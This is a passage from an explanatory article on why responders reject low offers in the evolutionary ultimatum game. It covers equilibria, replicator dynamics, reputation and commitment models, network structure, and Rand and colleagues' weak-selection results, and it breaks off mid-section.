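# Altruistic punishment in the evolving ultimatum game: why low offers get rejected and whether network structure matters

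## The game, the acceptance threshold and what people do

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game. The proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, both players receive the proposed shares; otherwise, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze ran the first experiment with the game in 1982, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. It has become a standard tool for studying fairness in economics, anthropology and biology.

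Researchers keep returning to the ultimatum game because people reject low offers. A responder who turns down a small share gives up money to leave the proposer with none, and people do this even with anonymous strangers they will not meet again. Natural selection should work against a habit that leaves a person worse off and brings nothing in return, and so should imitation, if people copy whoever does well. Theorists have looked for conditions under which the habit survives anyway, and some have looked for them in networks, where each player deals only with certain others. *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues, 2008) concludes that the habit arises "regardless of the underlying topology", that is, whatever the pattern of links between players.

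### Why theory predicts the smallest offer

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. Suppose the sum is ten euros in one-euro coins, the proposer must offer at least one coin, and both players care only about their own money. The responder decides last and accepts any offer, because even one euro is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers one euro and keeps nine. These two plans form the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. With smaller coins, the offer shrinks towards zero. The benchmark for all the models is this self-interested outcome, in which offers and demands are both close to zero.

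Most of those models describe a player with two numbers between 0 and 1. The offer *p* is the share the player gives away as proposer, and the acceptance threshold *q* is the smallest share the player accepts as responder. A deal goes through when the proposer's *p* is at least the responder's *q*.

Described this way, the game has many more equilibria than backward induction gives. Suppose a proposer offers 0.4 and the responder's threshold is also 0.4. If the proposer offers less, the responder rejects and the proposer loses 0.6. If the proposer offers more, the responder still accepts and the proposer keeps less. A responder who raises the threshold loses 0.4, and one who lowers it still receives 0.4. Neither player can gain by changing alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works at 0.1 or 0.7, so every matched pair *p* = *q* is a Nash equilibrium.

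Backward induction rules out nearly all of these equilibria because they rest on a threat. A responder with a threshold of 0.4 threatens to reject 0.3, but a responder who cares only about money would rather accept 0.3 once it was offered. Vanderschraaf (2025), in *“Anything Goes” in an Ultimatum Game?*, gives a small version in which two players divide a pie of six pieces and the proposer may offer one to five of them. Of the 25 combinations of offer and threshold, five are Nash equilibria, those in which the offer equals the threshold. The responder's strategy is a best reply to every possible offer in only one of these five, where the proposer offers one piece and the responder accepts any offer.

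The matched pair at 0.4 has another weakness that becomes important once strategies evolve. A responder who lowers the threshold to 0.3 still accepts offers of 0.4 and also gains from any offer of 0.3. A lower threshold therefore never does worse against a given set of offers and sometimes does better.

Thresholds are a simplification. With five possible offers, a responder has 32 possible rules, including odd ones like accepting two or four pieces but rejecting three. Only five of the 32 are thresholds that accept at least one offer. In Vanderschraaf's simulations, about 63% of 10,000 runs without mutation ended with proposers offering the minimum when responders could use all 32 rules. When responders could use only thresholds, populations most often ended at offers well above the minimum. Some of the generosity in evolutionary models may therefore come from limiting the available strategies.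 Nearly all of these models still use thresholds because the number of possible rules grows too fast to handle as the number of possible offers increases.

### Payoffs when two players meet

In most evolutionary models, two players who meet play the game twice, once in each role, with a sum of 1 at stake each time. If their strategies are (*p*₁, *q*₁) and (*p*₂, *q*₂), player 1's total depends on which offers are accepted.

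| Player 1's offer to player 2 | Player 2's offer to player 1 | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| goes through (*p*₁ ≥ *q*₂) | goes through (*p*₂ ≥ *q*₁) | 1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂ |
| goes through (*p*₁ ≥ *q*₂) | fails (*p*₂ < *q*₁) | 1 − *p*₁ |
| fails (*p*₁ < *q*₂) | goes through (*p*₂ ≥ *q*₁) | *p*₂ |
| fails (*p*₁ < *q*₂) | fails (*p*₂ < *q*₁) | 0 |

Suppose player 1 has the strategy (0.4, 0.3) and player 2 has the strategy (0.2, 0.1). Player 1 offers 0.4, which is above player 2's threshold of 0.1, so player 1 keeps 0.6 and player 2 receives 0.4. Then player 2 offers 0.2, which is below player 1's threshold of 0.3, so player 1 rejects and neither gets anything from the second game. The totals are 0.6 for player 1 and 0.4 for player 2.

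If player 1 had accepted, the totals would have been 0.8 for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2. The rejection reduced player 1's total by 0.2 and player 2's by 0.8. Player 1 ends up with less than if they had accepted, but with more than player 2, which can matter more when success means doing better than a rival.

Two players with the same strategy each earn 1 from a meeting if they accept each other's offers, because each gets back as responder what they give away as proposer. Han, Cao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* that the players' payoffs are then equal, however uneven the individual splits. A population in which everyone offers 0.05 therefore earns as much as one in which everyone offers 0.5, and selection can favour one offer over the other only when players with different strategies meet. Some modellers instead assign each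 player one role at random, which halves the expected payoffs but doesn't change their order.

### What people do

Experimental subjects offer more and reject more often than self-interest predicts. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, combine several meta-analyses and report a mean offer of 0.415 and a mean acceptance threshold of 0.271, with responders rejecting 16% of offers. In a pool of 97 studies, the most common offer is an even split, and fewer than 4% of proposers offer a tenth or less. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found similar figures in 75 results from 37 papers, with a mean offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%.

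The overall rejection rate understates how ready people are to reject low offers, because most proposers avoid making them. The rejection rate at each offer size is more informative. In Schank and Miller's summary, it falls in roughly a straight line as offers rise, from very high for the lowest offers to about 4% for offers of half or more. Two accounts differ on how often responders reject offers below 20%, but both put the rate far above the predicted zero. Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, report that responders in industrialised societies reject such offers "with a very high probability", whereas Vanderschraaf, who draws on standard surveys of the experiments, says they reject them about half the time.

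People still reject low offers when the stakes are large. Fehr and Henrich cite an experiment in Indonesia in which the stake equalled three months' income, and they judge the effect of high stakes to be minor or absent. Oosterbeek and colleagues did find fewer rejections when the sum was larger, so there is probably some effect. Behaviour also varies by culture. According to Vanderschraaf's survey, proposers in some societies with little market trade offer much less, and responders hardly ever reject. In others, proposers sometimes offer more than half and responders reject these offers, which a single acceptance threshold cannot describe.

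Experimenters usually measure thresholds by asking responders to commit to one before seeing the offer, which is called the strategy method. Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept under this method, so stated thresholds may be somewhat higher than the ones people act on. Thresholds also vary widely. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) pooled eight studies and found more thresholds above 0.25 and up to 0.5 than below 0.25, so the mean of 0.271 is not the result of many responders who would accept anything and a few who insist on half.

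The mean offer is 0.144 higher than the mean threshold. This gap is a separate puzzle, because the two are equal in a Nash equilibrium. If the typical responder would accept 0.27, a proposer who offers 0.41 seems to give up money unnecessarily, and Schank and Miller note that a stingier proposer should be able to exploit the difference.

Proposers offer more than they may need to partly because they don't know which responder they face, and a mistake can lose them more than it loses a responder. Akdeniz and van Veelen give an example with ten euros. A responder who rejects one euro loses one euro, while a proposer who offers one euro when two would have been enough loses eight. Proposers therefore do better if they leave a margin. The best margin depends on how responders' thresholds are spread, and a rough calculation shows that it can be very wide. Suppose that the chance of acceptance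 rises in a straight line from 0 for an offer of nothing to 1 for an offer of half, which is close to the pattern in the data. A proposer who offers a share *p*, up to half, then earns (1 − *p*) × 2*p* of the total on average. This is 0.32 for an offer of 0.2, 0.48 for an offer of 0.4 and 0.50 for an even split, which is the maximum, so a purely selfish proposer would offer these responders half.

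Self-interest can explain generous offers if enough responders are willing to reject low ones and their thresholds vary. The responders' behaviour is harder to explain, and an evolutionary model has to keep thresholds both high and varied to match the data.

### Altruistic punishment

Rejecting a low offer is the textbook case of altruistic punishment. Fehr and Henrich treat it as part of what they call strong reciprocity, a willingness to reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour even when doing so is costly and brings no economic reward, now or later. The lack of any reward makes the behaviour hard to explain, and experimenters have taken care to rule one out. Subjects never learn whom they are playing with, so they cannot gain a reputation for toughness by rejecting an offer. In several experiments, even the experimenter could see only the totals, not individual choices.

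"Altruistic" here refers only to material costs and benefits. A responder who rejects out of anger, with no thought for anyone else, still counts as an altruistic punisher. In a model, where players have no motives, altruistic punishment means having an acceptance threshold well above zero.

Researchers often conflate acceptance thresholds above zero with actual rejections and equal splits, but a population can have any one of these with little or none of the other two. If everyone offers 0.3 and has a threshold of 0.3, thresholds are well above zero, yet no one rejects an offer or splits evenly. If everyone offers 0.5 and has a threshold of 0, every split is even, although no one would reject a low offer. If everyone offers 0.1, and half the players have a threshold of 0 and the other half 0.2, half of all offers are rejected even though the average threshold is only 0.1. Modellers who report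 that punishment has evolved have usually measured thresholds. That doesn't show whether players still reject offers at a loss to themselves, or whether the population is fair, meaning that offers and thresholds are near one half. Human subjects have a middling average threshold, reject a modest number of offers and split evenly very often.

### How an evolutionary model works

Theorists, including Nowak, Page and Sigmund in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), have asked what happens when strategies evolve and nobody works them out by backward induction. Each player starts with some *p* and *q*, often chosen at random, and the model then repeats a short cycle. Players play the game, add up their payoffs and compare them with those of others. Strategies that earned more gain copies, either because their bearers leave more offspring or because other players imitate them.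 Occasionally a copy mutates, which brings in strategies that the population has lost or never had.

The simplest mathematical form of the cycle is the replicator equation, for a population so large that chance plays no part. Let *x* be the share of players who use a certain strategy, π the average payoff of that strategy and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x* (π − π̄).

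A strategy's share *x* grows when its payoff π is above the average π̄ and shrinks when it is below, at a speed that depends on the difference. Vanderschraaf uses a version with mutation at a rate δ among *n* strategies: d*x*/d*t* = (1 − δ) *x* (π − π̄) + δ (1/*n* − *x*). The second term pulls every strategy towards an equal share, so none disappears for good.

The two strategies from the numerical example illustrate the equation. Suppose a share *x* of a large population plays (0.4, 0.3), the rest play (0.2, 0.1), and everyone meets everyone. Two players with the same strategy earn 1 each. In a mixed meeting, the player with the higher threshold earns 0.6 and the other earns 0.4. The first strategy therefore earns 0.6 + 0.4*x* on average and the second earns 1 − 0.6*x*, so the first does better whenever *x* is above 0.4. The players who reject 0.2 take over the population if *x* starts at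 one half, but die out if it starts at one third. This result holds only while these are the only two strategies. A newcomer who offers 0.4 but accepts 0.2 would keep the 0.2 that rejecters give up, and would do better than them as long as anyone still offered 0.2.

On a network players usually compare themselves with one neighbour at a time. The update rule, the rule by which strategies are passed on, then needs a formula for the chance of copying. In one of the two rules that Sinatra and colleagues study, each player *i* picks a neighbour *j* at random and, if *j* has the higher total payoff Π, copies both of *j*'s numbers with probability

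(Π*ⱼ* − Π*ᵢ*) / (2 × the larger of the two players' numbers of neighbours).

The divisor keeps the probability from exceeding 1, since no one can earn more than 2 from a single neighbour. If the two players of the example have only each other, player 2 copies player 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.1. Had player 1 accepted the low offer, player 1 would have copied player 2 with probability (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2. Rejecting the offer therefore lowered player 1's payoff but also made player 1 the one who might be copied.

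### Who plays with whom

That reversal matters most when players compete with the same people they punish, which depends on the structure of the population. In a well-mixed population, each player is equally likely to play with and copy any other. If the population is large, a player who rejects an offer harms one stranger among thousands and hardly changes his or her own standing. Modellers compare this case with several kinds of network, in which players are points and links join neighbours, who play together. A player's degree is the number of neighbours he or she has.

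In a lattice, players sit on a regular grid and play with those next to them, most often four or eight others. All players have the same degree except those at the edges, which modellers usually remove by joining opposite sides of the grid. Clustering is the proportion of a player's pairs of neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, none of those neighbours are linked to each other, so clustering is zero. If diagonal neighbours are included, each player has eight, and 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked, which gives a clustering of about 0.43. When clustering is high, a player's opponents also play with one another, so groups of similar players can hold together.

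In a random network, links are placed by chance. In the Erdős–Rényi type, degrees vary a little around the average and very high degrees are rare. Sinatra and colleagues simulate 10,000 players with an average of four neighbours each. In an Erdős–Rényi network of that size, even one player with twenty neighbours would be very unlikely. Clustering is close to zero because two neighbours of the same player are no more likely to be linked than any other two players. Other modellers use regular random networks, in which links are random but every player has the same degree.

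Scale-free networks are far more unequal. The number of players with degree *k* falls off as a power of *k*, roughly as 1/*k*³ in Sinatra and colleagues' networks, so players with twice the degree are about eight times rarer. This decline is slower than in the random network. Most players have only a few neighbours, but a handful of hubs may have a hundred or more.

Hubs have an advantage that doesn't come from their strategy. Payoffs in this model add up over all neighbours, so a player with more neighbours earns more by playing more games. Suppose that everyone offers 0.3 and everyone accepts it, though thresholds differ. Each player then earns 1 per neighbour, so a hub with a hundred neighbours earns 100 and an ordinary player with four earns 4. An ordinary player who looks at the hub copies it with probability 96/200, nearly one half, and takes on both its offer and its threshold, even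 if the threshold never earned the hub anything.

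## Why rejection dies out in a large well-mixed population, and how reputation can save it

A well-mixed population has no hubs or neighbourhoods, so network structure cannot protect rejection from selection. Nowak and colleagues studied this case first in a reduced game with only two offers, a high offer *h* and a low offer *l*, both less than half of the sum. The numbers below use *h* = 0.4 and *l* = 0.1.

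A strategy is still a pair, the offer followed by the threshold. Self-interested players (G1) use (*l*, *l*), so they offer 0.1 and accept any offer. Lenient players (G2) use (*h*, *l*), so they offer 0.4 but would accept 0.1. Strict players (G3) use (*h*, *h*), so they offer 0.4 and reject 0.1. The remaining strategy, (*l*, *h*), offers 0.1 but rejects 0.1. It never earns more than the self-interested strategy against any opponent and sometimes earns less, so selection removes it.

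Two players who meet again play once in each role. The table gives the payoff to the player named on the left.

| | against self-interested (G1) | against lenient (G2) | against strict (G3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (G1) | 1 | 1 − *l* + *h* = 1.3 | *h* = 0.4 |
| Lenient (G2) | 1 − *h* + *l* = 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict (G3) | 1 − *h* = 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A strict player who meets a self-interested one keeps 0.6 as proposer and then rejects an offer of 0.1. A lenient player in the same position accepts the 0.1 and ends up with 0.7.

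### How lenient players undermine strict ones

When only two of the three strategies are present, the replicator equation takes a simple form. Let *x* be the share of self-interested players. If everyone else is lenient, self-interested players always earn 0.3 more, because they save 0.3 on each offer and nobody turns them down. Then

d*x*/d*t* = 0.3 *x* (1 − *x*),

and *x* rises to 1 from any starting point.

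If everyone else is strict, self-interested players earn 0.4 + 0.6*x* on average and strict players earn 1 − 0.4*x*. The difference is *x* − 0.6, which gives

d*x*/d*t* = *x* (1 − *x*) (*x* − 0.6).

Self-interested players now take over only if they start as more than 60% of the population. Below that share, strict players drive them out, so the punishers win when the two types start in equal numbers.

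When only lenient and strict players are present, every offer is 0.4, everyone accepts, and everyone earns 1. Selection therefore favors neither type, and under the equation their proportions stay constant whatever the starting mixture.

Low offers can still fail to spread in such a population if enough of its members would reject them. A proposer who switches from 0.4 to 0.1 gains 0.3 with each lenient responder and loses 0.6 with each strict one. If a share *y* of the population is strict, the switch raises the proposer's average payoff when 0.3 (1 − *y*) is greater than 0.6*y*, or when *y* is below one third. Low offers therefore do not spread as long as at least a third of the population would reject them, and the lenient members receive high offers too, even though they would not give up any payoff to reject a low one.

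But nothing keeps the strict share above a third. In a finite population, equally successful players leave different numbers of copies by chance, so the strict share wanders up and down, a process biologists call neutral drift. Sooner or later it falls below a third, and the next mutants who offer 0.1 spread until everyone is self-interested. The reverse change is much harder, because a few strict mutants in a self-interested population earn 0.6 while everyone else earns 1. They would have to reach 40% of the population before they earned as much as the self-interested players.

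Selection also pushes the drift toward leniency. Strict players earn as much as lenient ones until somebody offers 0.1, and then they earn 0.1 less. As Nowak and colleagues point out, the ratio of lenient to strict players therefore grows whenever there are any low proposers, even if the low proposers are dying out. In the replicator equation, the logarithm of this ratio grows at a rate of *l* times the share of low proposers. If mutation keeps low proposers at 1% and 90% of the high proposers are strict at the start, the strict share falls to a third after about 2,900 units of time. The population can look stable and fair during this time, even though it is losing the strict players who protect it. Once none are left, self-interested players need only about 31 units to grow from 1% to 99%.

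Free-riding by lenient players does more to eliminate punishment than direct competition from self-interested players. Alone against self-interested players, strict players would win if both started in equal numbers. But Nowak and colleagues conclude that any mixture of all three strategies ends with only self-interested players.

Restricting the game to two offers simplifies it drastically. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* concludes that a two-offer game on its own is an unsatisfactory guide to the full game, but becomes more useful when each equilibrium of the full game has its own matching two-offer game. The drift argument therefore needs support from models in which offers and thresholds can take any value.

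### The same decline with continuous strategies

Nowak and colleagues also simulated the full game, with small random changes to *p* and *q* in each generation, and both settled close to zero. Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, obtained the same result with 100 players who start with random strategies and all play one another. The mean threshold stays slightly above zero because mutation keeps producing new thresholds. The mean offer stays near the highest threshold in the population because proposers do better when they offer somewhat more than the average threshold. Page and Nowak put the final average offer at about one divided by the number of players, or 0.01 here, so it would be noticeable only in a very small group. Frequent mutation or weak selection can also keep both averages higher.

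Page and Nowak used adaptive dynamics to explain the path to zero. This method moves a population's average strategy in small steps toward the slightly different mutant that would earn the most. In the standard version, all players have the same *p* and *q*. If *p* is above *q*, a mutant who offers a little less still has every offer accepted, so offers fall. The threshold doesn't change, because no offer is below it. If *p* is below *q*, every offer is rejected and small changes make no difference.

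The standard method fails when the falling offer *p* reaches the threshold *q*. A mutant who offers slightly less than *q* is rejected and loses the whole of 1 − *p*, so the payoff jumps and has no slope there. The method therefore cannot show what happens at *p* = *q*, where all the matched equilibria lie.

Page and Nowak solved this by letting players differ slightly. They spread offers evenly over a band of width ε around the average *p*, and thresholds over a band of the same width around the average *q*. A small change in strategy now alters the share of deals that go through. When the average offer lies within ε/2 of the average threshold, a player's payoff changes with each number at these rates:

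- for the offer, (1 − *p*)/ε − (*p* − *q* + ε/2)/ε
- for the threshold, −*q*/ε

The first term for the offer is the gain from responders who accept only because the offer is slightly higher, each worth 1 − *p*. The second is the extra amount paid to those who would have accepted anyway. Raising the threshold slightly brings only a loss, because the responder rejects additional offers worth about *q* each and gets nothing in return.

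With *p* = *q* = 0.3 and ε = 0.02, the rates are 34.5 for the offer and −15 for the threshold. Offers quickly rise until responders no longer reject them, while thresholds fall. Once the average offer is more than ε/2 above the average threshold, thresholds stop moving and offers slowly fall until responders reject some of them. Thresholds then fall a little further, and the average strategy zigzags down to (0, 0).

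Selection drives this decline without relying on chance, whereas in the two-offer game drift can reduce the share of strict players even while nobody makes a low offer. With continuous strategies, proposers keep lowering their offers until responders reject them, and each cut favours the responders who reject least. The pressure weakens as thresholds fall, because rejecting an offer of 0.01 forfeits only a thirtieth as much as rejecting 0.3.

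### What changes when proposers have information

So far, proposers have known nothing about the responder they face. Nowak and colleagues next supposed that people who accept low offers may become known for it, and that high proposers then offer them less. In the two-offer game, *a* is the amount by which a high proposer's average offer to a responder with a low threshold falls below *h*. If high proposers recognise such a responder one time in ten and then offer 0.1 instead of 0.4, *a* is 0.03. Its largest possible value is *h* − *l* = 0.3, when high proposers recognise every such responder and always offer them 0.1.

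| | against self-interested (G1) | against lenient (G2) | against strict (G3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested (G1) | 1 | 1 − *l* + *h* − *a* | *h* − *a* |
| Lenient (G2) | 1 − *h* + *l* + *a* | 1 | 1 − *a* |
| Strict (G3) | 1 − *h* + *a* | 1 + *a* | 1 |

Strict and lenient players no longer earn the same from high proposers. A strict player receives 0.4 and a lenient one receives 0.4 − *a*. With a low proposer, a strict player still earns *l* = 0.1 less than a lenient one. Strict players therefore do better as long as low proposers make up less than *a*/(*a* + *l*) of the population. This limit is 23% for *a* = 0.03 and 9% for *a* = 0.01. A few low proposers are no longer enough to give lenient players the advantage, and selection restores the strict share whenever drift lowers it.

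| | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that self-interested players need in order to beat strict ones | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Advantage of self-interested players over lenient ones | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Advantage of strict players over lenient ones when nobody is self-interested | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For any *a* between 0 and 0.3, the population ends up either entirely self-interested or entirely strict, depending on the starting mixture. Nowak and colleagues expect the strict strategy to win in the long run if mutation or other random events keep disturbing the population, because it wins from a wider range of starting points. Strict players had this advantage over self-interested ones even without any information, since they needed only 40% of the population to win. Reputation keeps lenient players from eroding that advantage.

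At *a* = 0.3, the responder's threshold becomes a demand that the proposer must take or leave, which reverses the game. Lenient players now recognise everyone who would accept 0.1 and offer them only that, so they earn the same as self-interested players and can replace them by drift. Once lenient players exceed a quarter of the population, strict mutants can invade, because lenient players still offer them 0.4.

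To test the idea on the full range of strategies, Nowak and colleagues simulated 100 players who each played about 50 rounds as proposer and 50 as responder in every generation. A fraction *w* of all players learned of each accepted offer. Proposers offered their own *p* or, if it was smaller, the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. About one time in ten, a proposer offered *p* minus a random amount of up to 0.1. Without these reduced offers, players who all made the same offer would never discover who would accept less.

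With *w* = 0, offers and thresholds stay close to zero. As *w* increases, both climb towards one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More rounds per generation also make the outcome fairer, because other players have more chances to hear which offers a responder has accepted. A responder receives about five test offers in 50 rounds. If *w* is 0.1 and the responder accepts all five, any other player has roughly a 41% chance of hearing about at least one by the end of the generation. With ten rounds, and so only one test offer, the chance is about 10%.

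The same two players never need to meet twice, but news must reach a fixed fraction of the population. A *w* of 0.1 means ten people in a group of 100 and 100,000 in a city of a million. This kind of reputation is easier to imagine in a community where people talk about one another than in a large anonymous population.

Information makes thresholds rise in the simulation, but they stop near one half because of a restriction on strategies. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies with *p* + *q* ≤ 1, reasoning that people should not demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. They report that without this limit, a high level of information drives offers and thresholds towards 1, so proposers give away almost everything.

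### Is rejection for the sake of reputation altruistic?

Thresholds near one half meet the modellers' test for altruistic punishment but not the stricter definition, which rules out any material gain, now or later. A responder who rejects an offer of 0.1 loses that amount immediately but later receives better offers from people who would have offered less had they heard that the responder accepted. In the two-offer game with *a* = 0.03, four meetings with high proposers are enough to recover the loss.

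The strict players in the game without information come closer to real altruism. Their willingness to reject low offers keeps offers at 0.4 for everyone, so lenient players can free-ride on them and get the same benefit. With information, the high offers go to the players who would reject low ones, and punishment survives in the model because it now benefits the punishers themselves.

This leaves out the anonymous one-shot rejections that Fehr and Henrich count as strong reciprocity. Reputation can explain them only if people in the laboratory are acting on a disposition that benefits them elsewhere.

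### Commitment, and what the proposer has to know

In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) build on work by the economist Robert Frank. They distinguish the act of rejecting an offer, which always costs the responder something, from being committed to reject low offers, which can leave the responder better off. Suppose four euros are at stake and the proposer knows that the responder will turn down anything below two. The proposer then does best to offer two, and the responder gains without rejecting anything. The threat works only if the responder would carry it out, which anger can make possible by leading a person to prefer that both get nothing.

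On this view, reputation is one of several ways for proposers to learn who is committed. They must have some information about this before they make an offer, and they must act on it. It is enough that people with higher thresholds receive somewhat better offers on average, so proposers don't need to know the exact threshold or recognise every committed responder.

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen revised the model of Nowak and colleagues to examine how much proposers need to know. Proposers learn the responder's threshold with a fixed probability *s*, by whatever means. Each player has a threshold, an offer for responders whose threshold is unknown, and a maximum they will offer to match a known threshold. A proposer can therefore raise an offer for a tough responder as well as lower it for a lenient one. The model also does not require *p* + *q* to stay below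 1.

As *s* increases from zero, average thresholds rise, and so do offers to unknown responders, because they may also reject. A modest chance of recognition can therefore make proposers more generous even to strangers. At *s* = 1 the roles reverse, and responders can claim most of the sum. Akdeniz and van Veelen believe that people don't go this far because proposers can commit more easily than responders, but they left that out of the model. Like the restriction *p* + *q* ≤ 1, it is an added reason for the even split that doesn't follow from commitment itself.

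Bluffing is a harder problem, because a responder who seemed committed but accepted every offer would do better than one who really was committed. As bluffers multiplied, proposers would have less reason to believe anyone. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that a population with no commitment at all is not stable either, and they expect an endless struggle between proposers, committed responders and pretenders. They set aside the question of how commitment became credible and point out that people do reject low offers. This is a weak point, since rejection is the behaviour their argument is supposed to explain. Commitment also works only when proposers cannot choose their responders, since they would otherwise avoid the committed ones.

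Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an ultimatum game run by Fehr and Fischbacher in which proposers could see which offers their responder had accepted or rejected from others. Responders had higher thresholds than in a version without such records, as expected if some were building a reputation. Thresholds were still above zero without records, which reputation within the experiment cannot explain.

In another experiment, people who saw only photographs taken beforehand guessed better than chance who had rejected an unfair offer. Proposers may therefore have some idea whether a stranger will reject, as commitment requires, but this doesn't show that they would change their offers enough to make rejection worthwhile. Responders also reject less often when a computer generates the offer, or when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. This fits the commitment account, because a threat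 to reject can influence only a proposer who could make a better offer.

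## How random error and mutation keep rejection alive

Offers and thresholds fall close to zero in a large well-mixed population when better-paid strategies reliably replace worse-paid ones. Real selection is less reliable, because a successful player can die childless and people can imitate someone who earns less. *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) showed that enough randomness of this kind keeps thresholds well above zero even when nobody has a reputation.

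### A population in which luck matters

The model has 100 players, each with an offer *p* and a threshold *q*. In every generation, each player meets all 99 others and plays both roles with each of them, earning an average payoff of π per meeting. One player, picked at random, then dies, and a newcomer copies the strategy of a player chosen with probability proportional to exp(*w*π). Biologists call this one-at-a-time replacement a Moran process. With probability *u*, the newcomer instead gets a random strategy, with *p* and *q* each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

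The number *w* is the intensity of selection. Suppose one player earns 0.1 more per meeting than another. The higher earner is 1% more likely to be copied at *w* = 0.1, about 11% more likely at *w* = 1, and 2.7 times as likely at *w* = 10.

In genetic evolution, *w* is small if the game contributes little to a player's survival and reproduction compared with other factors, and *u* is the rate of genetic mutation. In cultural evolution, *w* is small if people find it hard to tell who is doing well, and *u* is the chance that someone tries a new strategy at random or misreads the one they are copying.

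### Two separate effects

Rand and colleagues worked out mathematically which strategies do best when selection is very weak. All strategies are then almost equally common, and those that selection favours are only slightly more common than the rest. Which strategies are favoured depends on *Nu*, the population size times the mutation rate, because this determines how many strategies are present at once. Without selection, a population of 100 contains on average 1.5 different strategies when *Nu* is 0.1, and 26 when it is 10.

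When mutations are rare, a new strategy dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so every contest is between two strategies. If a player who offers and demands a share *x* meets a rival who offers and demands slightly less, only the fairer player's offer is accepted. The fairer player earns 1 − *x* and the rival earns *x*, so the fairer player earns more whenever *x* is below one half.

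Like the strict players in the two-offer game, fairer players earn more on average than the others only when they make up more than a share *x* of the population. Strong selection eliminates them before they reach that share, but under weak selection their share can rise above *x* by chance.

A higher *x* beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. If the opponent's offer and threshold are equal, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected lead over that opponent is 2*x* − 3*x*², which is largest at *x* = 1/3. Rand and colleagues found the same optimum when *p* and *q* can differ.

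When mutations are frequent, many strategies are present together, and the best one is whichever earns most against a random opponent. A random responder accepts an offer *p* with probability *p*, so a proposer earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at one half. The best threshold is zero, because rejecting an offer now brings only a loss. Between these extremes, for *Nu* above 1, the most common strategy is

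*p* = (1 + *Nu*)/(4 + 2*Nu*) and *q* = 1/(2 + *Nu*).

| *Nu* | Most common offer | Most common threshold with it |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0 |

Weak selection favours players whose minimum acceptable offer is above zero, while frequent mutation favours players who offer more than the minimum they would accept themselves. If mutation is too frequent, the favoured minimum falls back to zero.

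### The match with human averages

Rand and colleagues also ran simulations of 100 million generations at many selection intensities. When selection is extremely weak, the average offer and threshold are both about 0.5. As selection gets stronger, thresholds fall faster than offers. Under strong selection, both approach the self-interested outcome.

At intermediate selection intensities, the model's averages match human behaviour, which Rand and colleagues summarise as mean offers of 0.3 to 0.5 and mean thresholds of 0.2 to 0.35. They found a range of intensities that match at each of three mutation rates, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Higher mutation rates require stronger selection to keep the total amount of randomness about the same. Larger populations require weaker selection, because chance has less influence in them. Individual offers vary more in the model than in experiments, and some exceed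 one half, which human offers rarely do.

To test the theory on people, Rand and colleagues recruited 140 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They received 20 cents for taking part and played one anonymous game for 40 cents. Before learning their role, each subject stated the lowest offer they would accept and then the offer they would make. Subjects also rated, on five-point scales, how clear it is which people in their daily lives are more or less successful, and how accurate first impressions are. The researchers used low clarity as a proxy for weak selection and unreliable first impressions as a proxy for a high mutation rate.

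The theory predicts that people who cannot easily see who is successful will offer more and demand more. People who find others inconsistent should offer more without demanding more. The regression coefficients fit both predictions:

| Rating | Effect on offer | Effect on lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer who is successful | −1.33 (*P* = 0.016) | −1.10 (*P* = 0.029) |
| First impressions more accurate | −1.24 (*P* = 0.031) | 0.29 (*P* = 0.568) |

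Adding controls for age, sex, income, education and US residence changed the results little. The support is still modest, because the sample is small and the p-values are not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment also did not manipulate anyone's surroundings, so people who see the world as unclear may differ in other ways that affect how they bargain. The link between first impressions and a mutation rate is especially loose.

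### Is it only drift towards one half?

Without selection, the average offer and the average threshold are both 0.5, the middle of the range from which mutants come. Weakening selection could therefore let the averages drift back towards the middle even if selection always favoured zero, but Rand and colleagues argued that drift alone would not make fair strategies more common than others. In their simulations with a mutation rate of about 0.06, the most common strategy at selection intensities from about 0.03 to 0.3 had a threshold above zero and an offer above the threshold. Only under strong selection did the most common strategy have the lowest positive offer and threshold that the simulation allowed.

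Their formula for weak selection makes it possible to check this reply. It gives each strategy a score, which is positive if selection makes the strategy more common than average. For strategies with *p* ≥ *q*, the score is

1/2 + (1 + *Nu*)*p* − (2 + *Nu*)*p*² + *q* − (1 + *Nu*/2)*q*².

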